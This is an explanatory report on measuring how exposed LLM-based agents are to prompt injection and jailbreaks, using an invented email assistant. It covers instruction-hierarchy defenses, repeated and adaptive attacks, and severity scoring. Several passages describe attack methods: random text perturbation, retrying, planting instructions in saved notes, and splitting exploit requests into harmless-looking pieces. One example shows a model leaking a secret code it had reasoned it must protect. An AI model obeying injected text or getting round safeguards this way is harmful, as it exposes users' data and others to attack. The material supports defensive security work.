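The models were also sensitive to how the ranks were written. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a notation in which the higher number wins, accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. They then changed the numbers slightly while keeping their order, which should not have affected the results. For five of the six models tested, at least 8 percent of tasks flipped between pass and fail.

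### Where the process breaks down

Kariyappa and Suh, at NVIDIA, divide the task of following the instruction hierarchy into three steps. The model has to find the relevant instructions, work out which ones take priority, and write a response that obeys them. They read the reasoning that models write before answering to see which step had failed.

All three steps can fail. In one test, a system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction never to reveal it. The user asked the model to rewrite its instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the code, then included the code in the outline. It had found and ranked the instructions correctly, but its answer violated them.

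The first step gets harder as more text follows the system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh gave Google's Gemma 4 31B a system prompt that told it to answer only in English, then had a user ask for French. The model followed the system prompt 61.7 percent of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight exchanges did. This was an artificial test of one model, but the email assistant also has a lot of text between its instructions and its reply. The supplier's attachment alone is six times as long as the system prompt and tool descriptions together.

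Gemma could still detect the conflict almost perfectly when that was its only task. Kariyappa and Suh therefore had a model check its own input or its draft answer for violations. For GPT-5.3, the better of these checks reduced violations by 86 percent under fixed attacks and by 45 percent under attacks that adapted to the defence.

### Marking the source of each token

Role labels normally enter the context window as special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. The words between them keep their usual embeddings, which don't depend on who wrote them. Several research designs try to give the model a stronger signal of each message's role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) reviews four of them.

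| Design | Method |
|---|---|
| StruQ | Adds special tokens that separate instructions from data, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data |
| SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows the legitimate instruction and one that follows the injected one |
| Instructional Segment Embeddings | Adds a learned list of numbers to every token's embedding, with a different list for each rank |
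| ASIDE | Rotates the embeddings of all data tokens |

Segment embeddings and ASIDE change the representation of each word. With segment embeddings, the model receives

E<sub>final</sub> = E<sub>token</sub> + E<sub>segment</sub>

so "send" in the supplier's email no longer has the same numbers as "send" in the manager's request. A rotation has a similar effect. It moves the data tokens in a different direction but preserves the distances and angles between them, so the relationships between their meanings survive.

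These designs partly address Pant and colleagues' complaint that an embedding carries no tag showing who wrote the text. But the model still has to learn how to use the tag, and its later layers still mix trusted and untrusted text. Neither design stops a tagged instruction from influencing a tool call.

SecAlign changes the training more than the input. According to Bolliger and Jäger, training on pairs of answers made the gap between the log probabilities of good and bad answers 2.8 times as large as ordinary fine-tuning did.

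Bolliger and Jäger combined special tokens, segment embeddings and training on pairs of answers in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used five ranks: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data from tools. Their tests suggested that the segment embeddings mainly changed how readily the model refused and did less to improve how accurately it resolved conflicts.

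They also made the training treat some violations as worse than others. For each pair of answers, the model had to favor the good one by an extra margin of

δ = α × (j − i) × (4 − i)

where i is the rank that should win, j is the rank that should lose, and the ranks run from 0 for the platform to 4 for tool data. They set α to 0.3. If tool data overrides the platform's policy, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. If tool data overrides the user's message, it is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3.

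This weighting resolved more conflicts correctly than ordinary training on pairs, with half as many needless refusals. It resembles the damage side of the attack-surface metric because it gives more weight to violations of more privileged instructions. However, it gives the smallest margin to a supplier's email that overrides the manager's request, even though such an email could do the most damage to the building firm. A developer using this scheme for the email assistant would have to choose different weights.

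Another approach intervenes while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. A model has many attention heads, each of which adds up contributions from earlier tokens. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for heads in which a lower-ranking instruction contributes more to the next word than the higher-ranking one. In those heads, their method, V-Steer, scales up the stored numbers for the higher-ranking text and scales down the stored numbers for the lower-ranking text.

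On one set of conflicts, this method raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt from 4.9 to 92.0 percent. It requires access to the model's internals, and something has to identify the two conflicting passages beforehand. The email assistant's harness can locate the supplier's email but not the hostile sentence in it. It could reduce the influence of the whole email, but that would presumably make it harder for the assistant to use the prices in it.

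### A trained preference as a privilege boundary

Bolliger and Jäger compare the instruction hierarchy to a security rule from the 1970s that less trusted data must never alter anything more trusted. A conventional system can enforce this rule by comparing two trust labels whenever a program tries to write data. A trained model has learned to favor the more trusted source, but no step in its computation compares labels and blocks violations.

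A model's behavior can depend on things that should be irrelevant to privilege, such as the exact numbers used to rank instructions, the amount of harmless text between them, or claims of authority. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 6.8 percent of one set of conflicts with the user. When both instructions came from the user, it followed the one credited to a higher authority, such as a CEO, 42.1 percent of the time, although anyone can write that the CEO requires something. This model is old and fairly small, but the result shows that the authority a model learns to give an instruction can differ from the authority the instruction was assigned.

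Attackers can also retry. If hidden instructions succeed 0.21 percent of the time, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra, and each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker will need about 480 attempts on average to succeed once. Retrying doesn't help an attacker open a file when the kernel denies access, because the kernel applies the same rule to every request.

Operating systems also fail, and a kernel flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A model that scores well on a hierarchy test might even allow fewer successful attacks than a badly written kernel. But programmers can usually trace a kernel flaw to a mistake in the code, correct it, and check that the same attack no longer works. When a model obeys a hostile email, there may be no single mistake to correct. Developers can train it on similar emails, but they can't inspect the new weights to confirm that every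 rewording will fail.

The ranking also relies on accurate labels, but a harness can give text a higher rank than its source warrants (He, Chen and colleagues, *When Context Gets Root*, 2026).

Even so, the training is useful for tasks that don't require the model to be right every time. It lets the assistant confirm a delivery address when a supplier asks but ignore a request for the whole inbox, a distinction that file permissions can't make. It also settles conflicts between instructions when nobody is attacking, such as when a developer wants short answers and a user asks for a long one.

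Training a model to give instructions different levels of privilege doesn't change what an assistant's code is allowed to do, and only code outside the model can take a tool away. If an email assistant obeys instructions in a supplier's email, it can still read the manager's whole mailbox and send messages from the manager's address. A security analyst should therefore give the email's text the same privilege as the manager's chat messages for as long as both can lead to the same tool calls.

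The training makes an attack less likely to succeed, so its effect belongs on the effort side, but the original metric counts only access rights there. The analyst can instead record a measured attack success rate next to each entry point, with the model version and the kind of attack tested. The software company has to measure the rate again when the supplier releases a new version, even if the company hasn't changed its own code.

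## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

The mail-server metric measures effort only by the access rights an attacker needs, so the email assistant's mail body and attachments both get the lowest value, 1, regardless of which model reads them.

An attacker who already has access to a language model still has to find a text that makes the attack succeed. Most of the effort goes into that search, which an analyst can measure in attempts, queries, money or working hours.

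### Units of effort

An attempt is one try against the real target, such as one email to the office manager. A query is one run of a model, possibly on the attacker's own account, where the building firm can't see it. An attack can take far more queries than attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) mentions an automated method that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. After those 256,000 queries, the attacker might need only one attempt.

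Query counts are easy to convert into money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading the assistant's 20,000-token context window costs 16 cents and writing a 500-token reply costs 2 cents. An attacker who built a copy of the assistant could test 1,000 hostile emails for about $180, but someone else would pay for the tokens if the attacker sent the emails to the office manager instead.

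Working hours, unlike a count of queries, include the time spent studying a defense and inventing a way around it. But they depend heavily on who does the work, and they apply only to the first person who finds an attack, since others can copy it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 therefore rates jailbreaks partly by how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and separately by the human effort needed to turn it into an attack.

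### How success grows with repeated attempts

Suppose that a hostile email has a 2 percent chance of making the assistant send private data to the attacker. If every attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.87

The attacker needs 50 attempts on average and has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within 35. Sending a hundred strange emails to one firm might alarm the manager, but an attacker who doesn't care which firm they compromise can instead send one email to each of 100 firms that use the assistant. On average, two of these attacks will succeed.

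Attempts aren't independent if they are all the same. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues turned off the randomness in several models' answers and sent unaltered harmful requests up to 500 times, but the success rate barely rose. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the attempts at least produced different responses, while a low result means the tester mostly repeated the same experiment.

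Independence also fails when some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 4 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. The average is still 2 percent, but 100 attempts on each task will succeed on only 49 percent of tasks rather than 87 percent. For a given average, any such variation lowers the success rate after repeated attempts.

The effect can be large in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt result.

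| Attempts | Measured success (%) | Predicted if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 63 | 99.2 |

The prediction is reasonable for 10 attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because some of the test cases were much harder than others. The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

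Hughes and colleagues measured how often attacks on 2024 models succeeded as the number of attempts grew. They randomly changed the text of 159 harmful requests, for example by capitalizing letters, until the model gave a harmful answer or they had tried 10,000 versions of the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of the unaltered requests on a single try. With altered text, it gave harmful answers to 41 percent of the requests within 100 versions and 78 percent within 10,000. On GPT-4o, an attack with 100 versions cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

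They found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN<sup>−b</sup>

ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although it underestimated the rate for the models that were easiest to break. A developer could use such a curve to estimate the results of a large attack without running one.

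*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. A similar curve can arise because success rates differ between requests. For example, if the chances of success on a single attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), which is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. If every request instead had a chance of one half, which is the same average, only 0.2 percent would remain after 9. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test, so a curve fitted to requests for dangerous chemistry may not describe hostile emails to a building firm.

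An attack that worked once may not work again. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted their successful prompts, only about 20 percent of the new answers were harmful. An attacker who finds an email that works on a copy of the assistant may still have to send it several times.

For a test that has already stored its results, *Depth, Not Breadth* gives a formula for the expected number of queries before the first success. With k successes among M stored attempts in random order, the first success comes on average at position

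(M + 1)/(k + 1)

Twenty successes in 1,000 attempts give 1,001/21, or about 48 queries. The paper reports the median of this number over the requests that succeeded at least once. A reader also needs to know how many requests never succeeded, because the median can be low even if the attack fails on most requests.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

All these calculations start from a measured success rate, which depends on the attacker. Many developers test a defense against a stored collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose search program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues argue that both practices make weak defenses look strong.

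"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. For each defense, the researchers chose an attack they expected to work and adapted it. Their automated attacks proposed candidate texts, scored the results, and used the best ones to guide the next round. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

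| Defense | Method | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, found by automated search | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100 |
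| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model to resist prompt injection | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | 100 |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95 |

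On the stored attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent for MetaSecAlign. These rates describe how the model responds to one particular set of texts, and an attacker can write others. The formula's estimate of about 50 attempts at a 2 percent success rate may therefore not hold for new attacks. Maloyan similarly argues that the measured success rate is a sound estimate of vulnerability only for a fixed family of attacks.

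The automated search succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time when it had no information about how the defense worked, and full knowledge of the design raised that to 95 percent. People did better than the search program on a selected subset of the tests, where the program succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The high percentages in the table don't measure effort either. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defense on its own benchmark, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors shouldn't count as secure in the way that good cryptography is. That standard is right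 for a bank's payment system. For the office manager's assistant, needing a day of cluster time per firm would deter most fraudsters, at least until someone published an email that worked everywhere. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A fixed test is still informative when it gives a bad result. If the stored attacks succeed 30 percent of the time, an attacker can do at least that well by copying them.

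### Published figures from late 2026

Gray Swan built a benchmark for indirect prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports the following success rates.

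| Model | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 percent.

The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Gray Swan selected them because they worked on several models. Anthropic left out the models that contestants had targeted, since models tend to do worse on attacks written for them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody had tailored the attacks to Fable 5.1. A determined attacker would probably achieve a success rate higher than 1 percent in 15 attempts.

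The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the type of task. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1 percent of cases in graphical interfaces, 0.3 percent in coding and none in tool use, the category closest to the email assistant. The difference was larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against it failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. A buyer should therefore ask for the figure that matches the planned harness.

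The best recent evidence on how many expert hours an attack takes concerns jailbreaks. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to get working exploits for known software flaws out of Fable 5.1. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the team found no universal jailbreak and didn't get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task. Another contractor, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

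Whether Trajectory Labs succeeded depends on the definition of success. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into harmless-looking pieces, such as fixes and worked examples, and never told the model what they were for. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic doesn't count these as failures of Fable 5.1's safeguards because its policy allows each piece, though the result for the owner of the attacked software would be the same either way.

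The 74 hours also don't show how long a successful attack on Fable 5.1 alone would take. If successes occur at a constant rate, a team that sees none in 74 hours can be 95 percent confident only that the average wait is longer than about 25 hours.

### Comparing two versions of a model

When SAP's developers added features to their component, the researchers could find the new functions in the code and recalculate the score. A model update can change the response to any text without changing the interface, and analysts have no list of changes to inspect, so they can only learn how the effort an attack takes has changed by measuring it again.

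A tester has to search for new attacks, because the supplier may have trained the new version on the old ones.

A model update may make some attacks harder but not others. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of prompt injections after 15 attempts fell from 6.5 to 1.0 percent. In a separate test of openly harmful requests, run without a system prompt, the share of responses that gave some help rose from 3.1 to 5.3 percent. With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service, both versions gave such help in only about 0.5 percent of cases. A software company should therefore test a new model inside its own harness, with its own system prompt.

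Other releases show similarly mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Earlier that year, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had set a new record on Gray Swan's benchmark, while its coding and computer-use safety scores fell between those of two older models.

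The tests change too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0 percent against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8 percent for the same model. By then, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun running it with filters that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Comparing the earlier 2.0 percent for Opus 5 with the 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 would suggest that the rate halved, but on the same test it fell by almost four fifths, from 4.8 to 1.0 percent.

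Those filters also make it less clear which model a version name refers to. Opus 4.8 answered in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs and in 23 percent of runs overall. Attack success rates were similarly low for both models, so the substitution made little difference here. But a supplier could replace the older model and change many responses without renaming the product.

Detecting a small difference in attack success rates takes many attempts. A tester needs about 23,500 independent attempts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 0.2 percent from one of 0.1 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 18 cents per attempt, this costs about $4,200 per version. A small software company may only be able to afford a test that detects large changes. If that test finds no difference, the company should not conclude that the two versions are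 equally safe.

### What a report on effort should state

Suppose the software company hires two testers to attack the email assistant through the mail body. A useful summary of the test would look like this.

| Item | The invented test |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt, tools and filters, all as in the product |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the system prompt, tools and filters, and sees the replies, but has no access to the weights |
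| Budget | 40 working hours and 2,500 practice queries, costing $450 |
| Attempts | 300 emails, 10 in each of 30 scenarios |
| Success criterion | The harness sends private data to an address the attacker chose |
| Result | 6 successes, or 2 percent |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 4.3 percent, if the attempts are independent |

The report should include the practice queries because the testers used them to improve the emails before measuring the 2 percent rate. Without the practice, the rate might have been much lower.

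The criterion in the table is easy to check, since the harness either sent the data or didn't. Whether an answer is harmful is harder to judge, and testers often use another model to judge this. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the judging model too, so they checked every success by hand. Hughes and colleagues also reviewed the answers their automatic judge flagged.

A wide interval allows very different predictions. At a success rate of 0.7 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 50 percent, compared with about 99 percent at a rate of 4.3 percent. The rate remains uncertain even when no attack succeeds. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, but if those scenarios are a random sample with one attempt each, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent.

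The report should also break down the successes by scenario. If all six came from emails that imitate a supplier's change of bank details, an attacker who uses such emails can succeed in far fewer than the 50 attempts that the 2 percent average implies.

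## Weighting each entry point by the damage it allows

A building firm can't judge a 2 percent success rate for emailed attacks without knowing what the attacker gains from each success. The firm can probably live with that rate if a successful attack only produces a rude answer in the chat window, but the rate is far too high if a successful attack sends the firm's quotes to a competitor.

Damage is also easier to analyze than the text that causes it. Nobody can check all 10<sup>60,000</sup> possible attachments, but the email assistant's harness can run only five tools, and a developer can read the code to see what each one does.

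| Tool | What an attacker who controls the model could do with it |
|---|---|
| Read messages | Learn any price, contract term or bank detail in the mailbox |
| Open attachments | Learn the contents of any attached file |
| Fetch web pages | Send data out in a web address |
| Save notes | Plant instructions for later sessions |
| Send email | Send data out, order goods or announce new payment details in the manager's name |

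Attackers can combine tools, for instance by reading a contract and then mailing it to themselves. Five tools give 31 combinations of one or more, so an analyst can consider them all. The analyst assumes that the attacker has already taken over the model and works out what the harness would then let it do, so there is no need to predict how the model will respond to a particular text.

### Damage through tools and damage through words

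Maloyan points out that once a model has tools, an attack can affect more than information. The table above covers the damage done through tools, which depends on the harness and the manager's access rights. The software company can change both.

A model can also do damage through what it tells people. The email assistant could tell the manager that the supplier has a new bank account, and the manager could then pay a fraudster without the assistant using its mail tool. A public chatbot with no tools could teach a user how to make a poison. The harness code does not list what a model can teach. The damage depends on what the model knows, how convincing it is, and what the reader does next.

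Attacks can also differ in whom they harm. In a prompt injection against the assistant, the attacker is a stranger and the victim is usually the building firm. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot to learn about poisons, the user is the attacker and the victim may be someone who has never used the chatbot. An analyst who scores only the owner's losses would miss the harm to that victim.

### Scoring the email assistant

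The attack-surface ratio, damage potential divided by effort, needs a number for each level. The following numbers are invented, like the assistant itself.

| Value | Damage potential | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing text from public information | Anyone on the internet can do it |
| 3 | Reading the mailbox | Requires a signed-in user |
| 5 | Sending email from the manager's address | Requires the software company's access |

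All six entry points get a damage value of 5 because their text enters the same context window, and the model can call the mail tool after reading any of it. This applies even to a web page that the assistant fetches only to read public prices, which might otherwise get a 1.

| Entry point | Damage ÷ effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mail body | 5/1 | 5.00 |
| Attachment | 5/1 | 5.00 |
| Web page | 5/1 | 5.00 |
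| Chat | 5/3 | 1.67 |
| Saved notes | 5/3 | 1.67 |
| System prompt | 5/5 | 1.00 |

The total is 15 + 10/3 + 1 = 19.33. More than three quarters of it comes from the three entry points that strangers can use.

The notes get an effort value of 3 on the assumption that only the assistant, working for a signed-in user, writes to them. The hidden sentence in the supplier's price list breaks that assumption. If outsiders can write to the notes through a web page, the notes score 5/1 and the total rises to 22.67.

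### Sum or maximum

Dropping web access would lower the total from 19.33 to 14.33, or 26 percent. The largest single score would remain 5, because a stranger could still send an email or an attachment. The better measure of the improvement, the total or the largest score, depends on whether attacks through different entry points succeed or fail together.

A sum makes sense for Courier because its functions contain different code. A mistake in the function that receives a login name usually doesn't affect the one that reads a mail file, so each additional function gives an attacker another chance. The assistant's entry points, by contrast, all lead to the same model, so one hostile paragraph may work through several of them.

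Suppose an attacker puts the same paragraph in an email, an attachment and a web page, and each copy has a 2 percent chance of working. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 5.9 percent. Removing web access lowers it to 4.0 percent. If the copies either all work or all fail, the chance is 2 percent with or without web access. The sum of the individual chances is a reasonable guide in the first case, and their maximum is in the second.

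Most real attacks probably fall in between. The harness labels an email and a web page differently, and a model may have been trained on more hostile web pages than hostile attachments. The maximum also doesn't reflect partial progress, since it wouldn't fall until the company had dealt with all three outside entry points. An email assistant has to read email, so its maximum will stay at 5 as long as a stranger's message can lead it to send an email.

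### Ranks used as quantities

The values 1, 3 and 5 rank three kinds of damage, but the calculation uses them as amounts. This makes sending email exactly five times as harmful as producing public text, a ratio nobody has measured.

The damage scale doesn't affect the ranking of the assistant's entry points, because they all have the same damage value. The total is 5 × (3 + 2/3 + 1/5). Replacing the 5 with 100 would multiply every score by 20 and leave the percentages unchanged.

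The choice of damage values can change which of two systems appears more exposed, even if the three kinds of damage stay in the same order. Suppose a news summarizer reads 20 public websites and can only show text to its user. Its websites alone score 20 × 1/1 = 20, slightly more than the whole email assistant, although the summarizer can't read or send anyone's mail. If the damage values were 1, 10 and 100, the websites would still score 20 but the assistant would score 386.67. The maximum ranks the assistant higher with either set of values.

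The effort values have a similar effect. Letting outsiders write to the notes raises the assistant's total by 17 percent on the original scale of 1, 3 and 5, by 12 percent with effort values of 1, 2 and 3, and by 28 percent with values of 1, 10 and 100.

The software company can avoid most of this arithmetic by recording damage and effort separately. The sentence "Anyone on the internet can try to make the assistant send email, by three routes" contains the most important information in the table and doesn't depend on a scale. A total is still convenient for tracking one product over time, provided the values stay fixed and nobody mistakes a 26 percent fall in the total for a 26 percent fall in expected losses.

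### Schemes that score attacks and flaws

Several existing schemes also rate severity, though most rate an attack or a flaw instead of an entry point. DREAD, which originated at Microsoft, uses five ratings, which analysts usually average: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the five concern how easy an attack is, so an easy attack that does little damage can outrank a much more damaging one. For example, an attack rated 2 for damage and 10 for everything else averages 8.4, which is higher than the 7.6 average of an attack rated 10 for damage and 7 for everything else.

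In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used DREAD to rate fifty attacks on language models used in education. The four they rated critical were adversarial prompts, direct prompt injection, jailbreaks that take several steps, and token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words to get them past a filter. An attacker can attempt all four by typing into the model's prompt, which may have contributed to their high ratings. Limiting the study to education gave the damage rating a concrete meaning, such as the exposure of students' personal data or changes to teaching material.

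Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested four vulnerability scoring schemes on 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, without focusing on one sector. They had three language models rate every attack, averaged the ratings and checked the models' reasoning themselves. The scores barely varied between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many factors in these schemes don't suit attacks on language models, particularly factors with a fixed set of permitted values.

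The raters may also be partly responsible. Averaging three models' ratings and rounding the result removes some of the variation. As a check, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the same models rate nine ordinary software flaws. The results closely matched the official ratings, but those were public and could have been in the models' training data. A more basic difficulty is that the damage a jailbreak does depends on the harness. The same text may do almost nothing to the news summarizer but expose a whole mailbox through the email assistant, so a rater who doesn't know the harness has little reason to choose a 3 over an 8.

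The best-known of the four schemes is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score counts three kinds of damage: loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 counts them once for the flawed system and again for other systems the attack reaches. These categories suit damage done through tools quite well. If a hostile email makes the assistant leak a contract, confidentiality is lost, and if it plants a false note, integrity is lost. The categories suit damage done through words less well, because a chatbot can give a fluent answer about poisons while its own data stays intact, private and available.

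### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has built a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The idea is that an agent's features multiply the harm of an ordinary flaw. The analyst rates ten features as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1), including autonomy, tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. The formula is

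score = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M

B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T depends on whether an exploit exists. It ranges from 0.5 for a purely theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already use, and its default is 0.97. M is 1 for weak or missing defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant without relevant tools until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, and the features add up to 6.5. The increase is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the final score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from "low" to "high".

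The formula gives little weight to the damage. With features of 6.5 and the default T, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would score 6.3. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four severity bands, but their final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are "critical". A compromised water-treatment agent that shuts off a city's supply scores 9.2, while an agent that keeps an administrator's login details from an earlier session scores 9.7.

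OWASP tells analysts to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the formula can't put those seven in order. OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, and an average of several scores is meaningless. The formula has the same problem because it adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result.

An agent with strong defenses can score at most 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is "medium", however much damage a successful attack would do. OWASP describes 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report their experience.

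OWASP's advice on high scores is more useful than the third digit of the score. When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the original flaw would change little. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC, another of the four schemes that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested. With SSVC, an organization follows a decision tree to decide how urgently to act, so it doesn't need to do arithmetic on ranks.

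### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Companies that train the most capable models use a different kind of severity scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones.

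In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model, Astra, the higher rating for the first time. *Path to Astra* explains that the model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes what the model could do in a suitable harness, so Astra would have the same rating inside an email assistant with five tools as inside an agent that can run any program.

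Anthropic's framework has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version set required safeguards for each level of ability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite introduced reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. It still includes thresholds, such as one for help with new chemical or biological weapons and another for AI that doubles the overall rate of AI progress.

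Both companies therefore count some damage that a model does only through words, such as explaining something that helps a person make a weapon. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it didn't meet the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing to the first version's "Critical" level for persuasion, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. The disagreement is partly about how likely models are to reach that level, since such a model could surely cause severe harm, unlike one that only writes slightly better advertisements.

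| Scheme | What it rates | What it counts as damage |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | An attack | Harm done and number of people affected |
| CVSS 4.0 | A flaw | Lost confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the flawed system and beyond it |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an agent | The same as CVSS, increased according to the agent's features |
| OpenAI's framework | A model's abilities | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
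| Anthropic's policy | A model's abilities and the company's overall risk | Catastrophes, such as those from new weapons |

The safety frameworks' thresholds are too high to help the software company rank its entry points, because losing every quote the building firm has ever received would fall far below them. OpenAI can't use DREAD or CVSS to decide whether to release Astra. An analyst of a deployed system needs both the developer's assessment of the model and a list of what the harness lets the model reach.

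### When the damage potential is unknown

All these scores assume that someone knows what the model could do. A mail server's administrator can look up the root account's privileges, which will be the same next year. A general model may have abilities that its developer didn't find in testing, and its users may connect it to tools or set it tasks that nobody had considered. The score of 5 for the email assistant could then be far too low.

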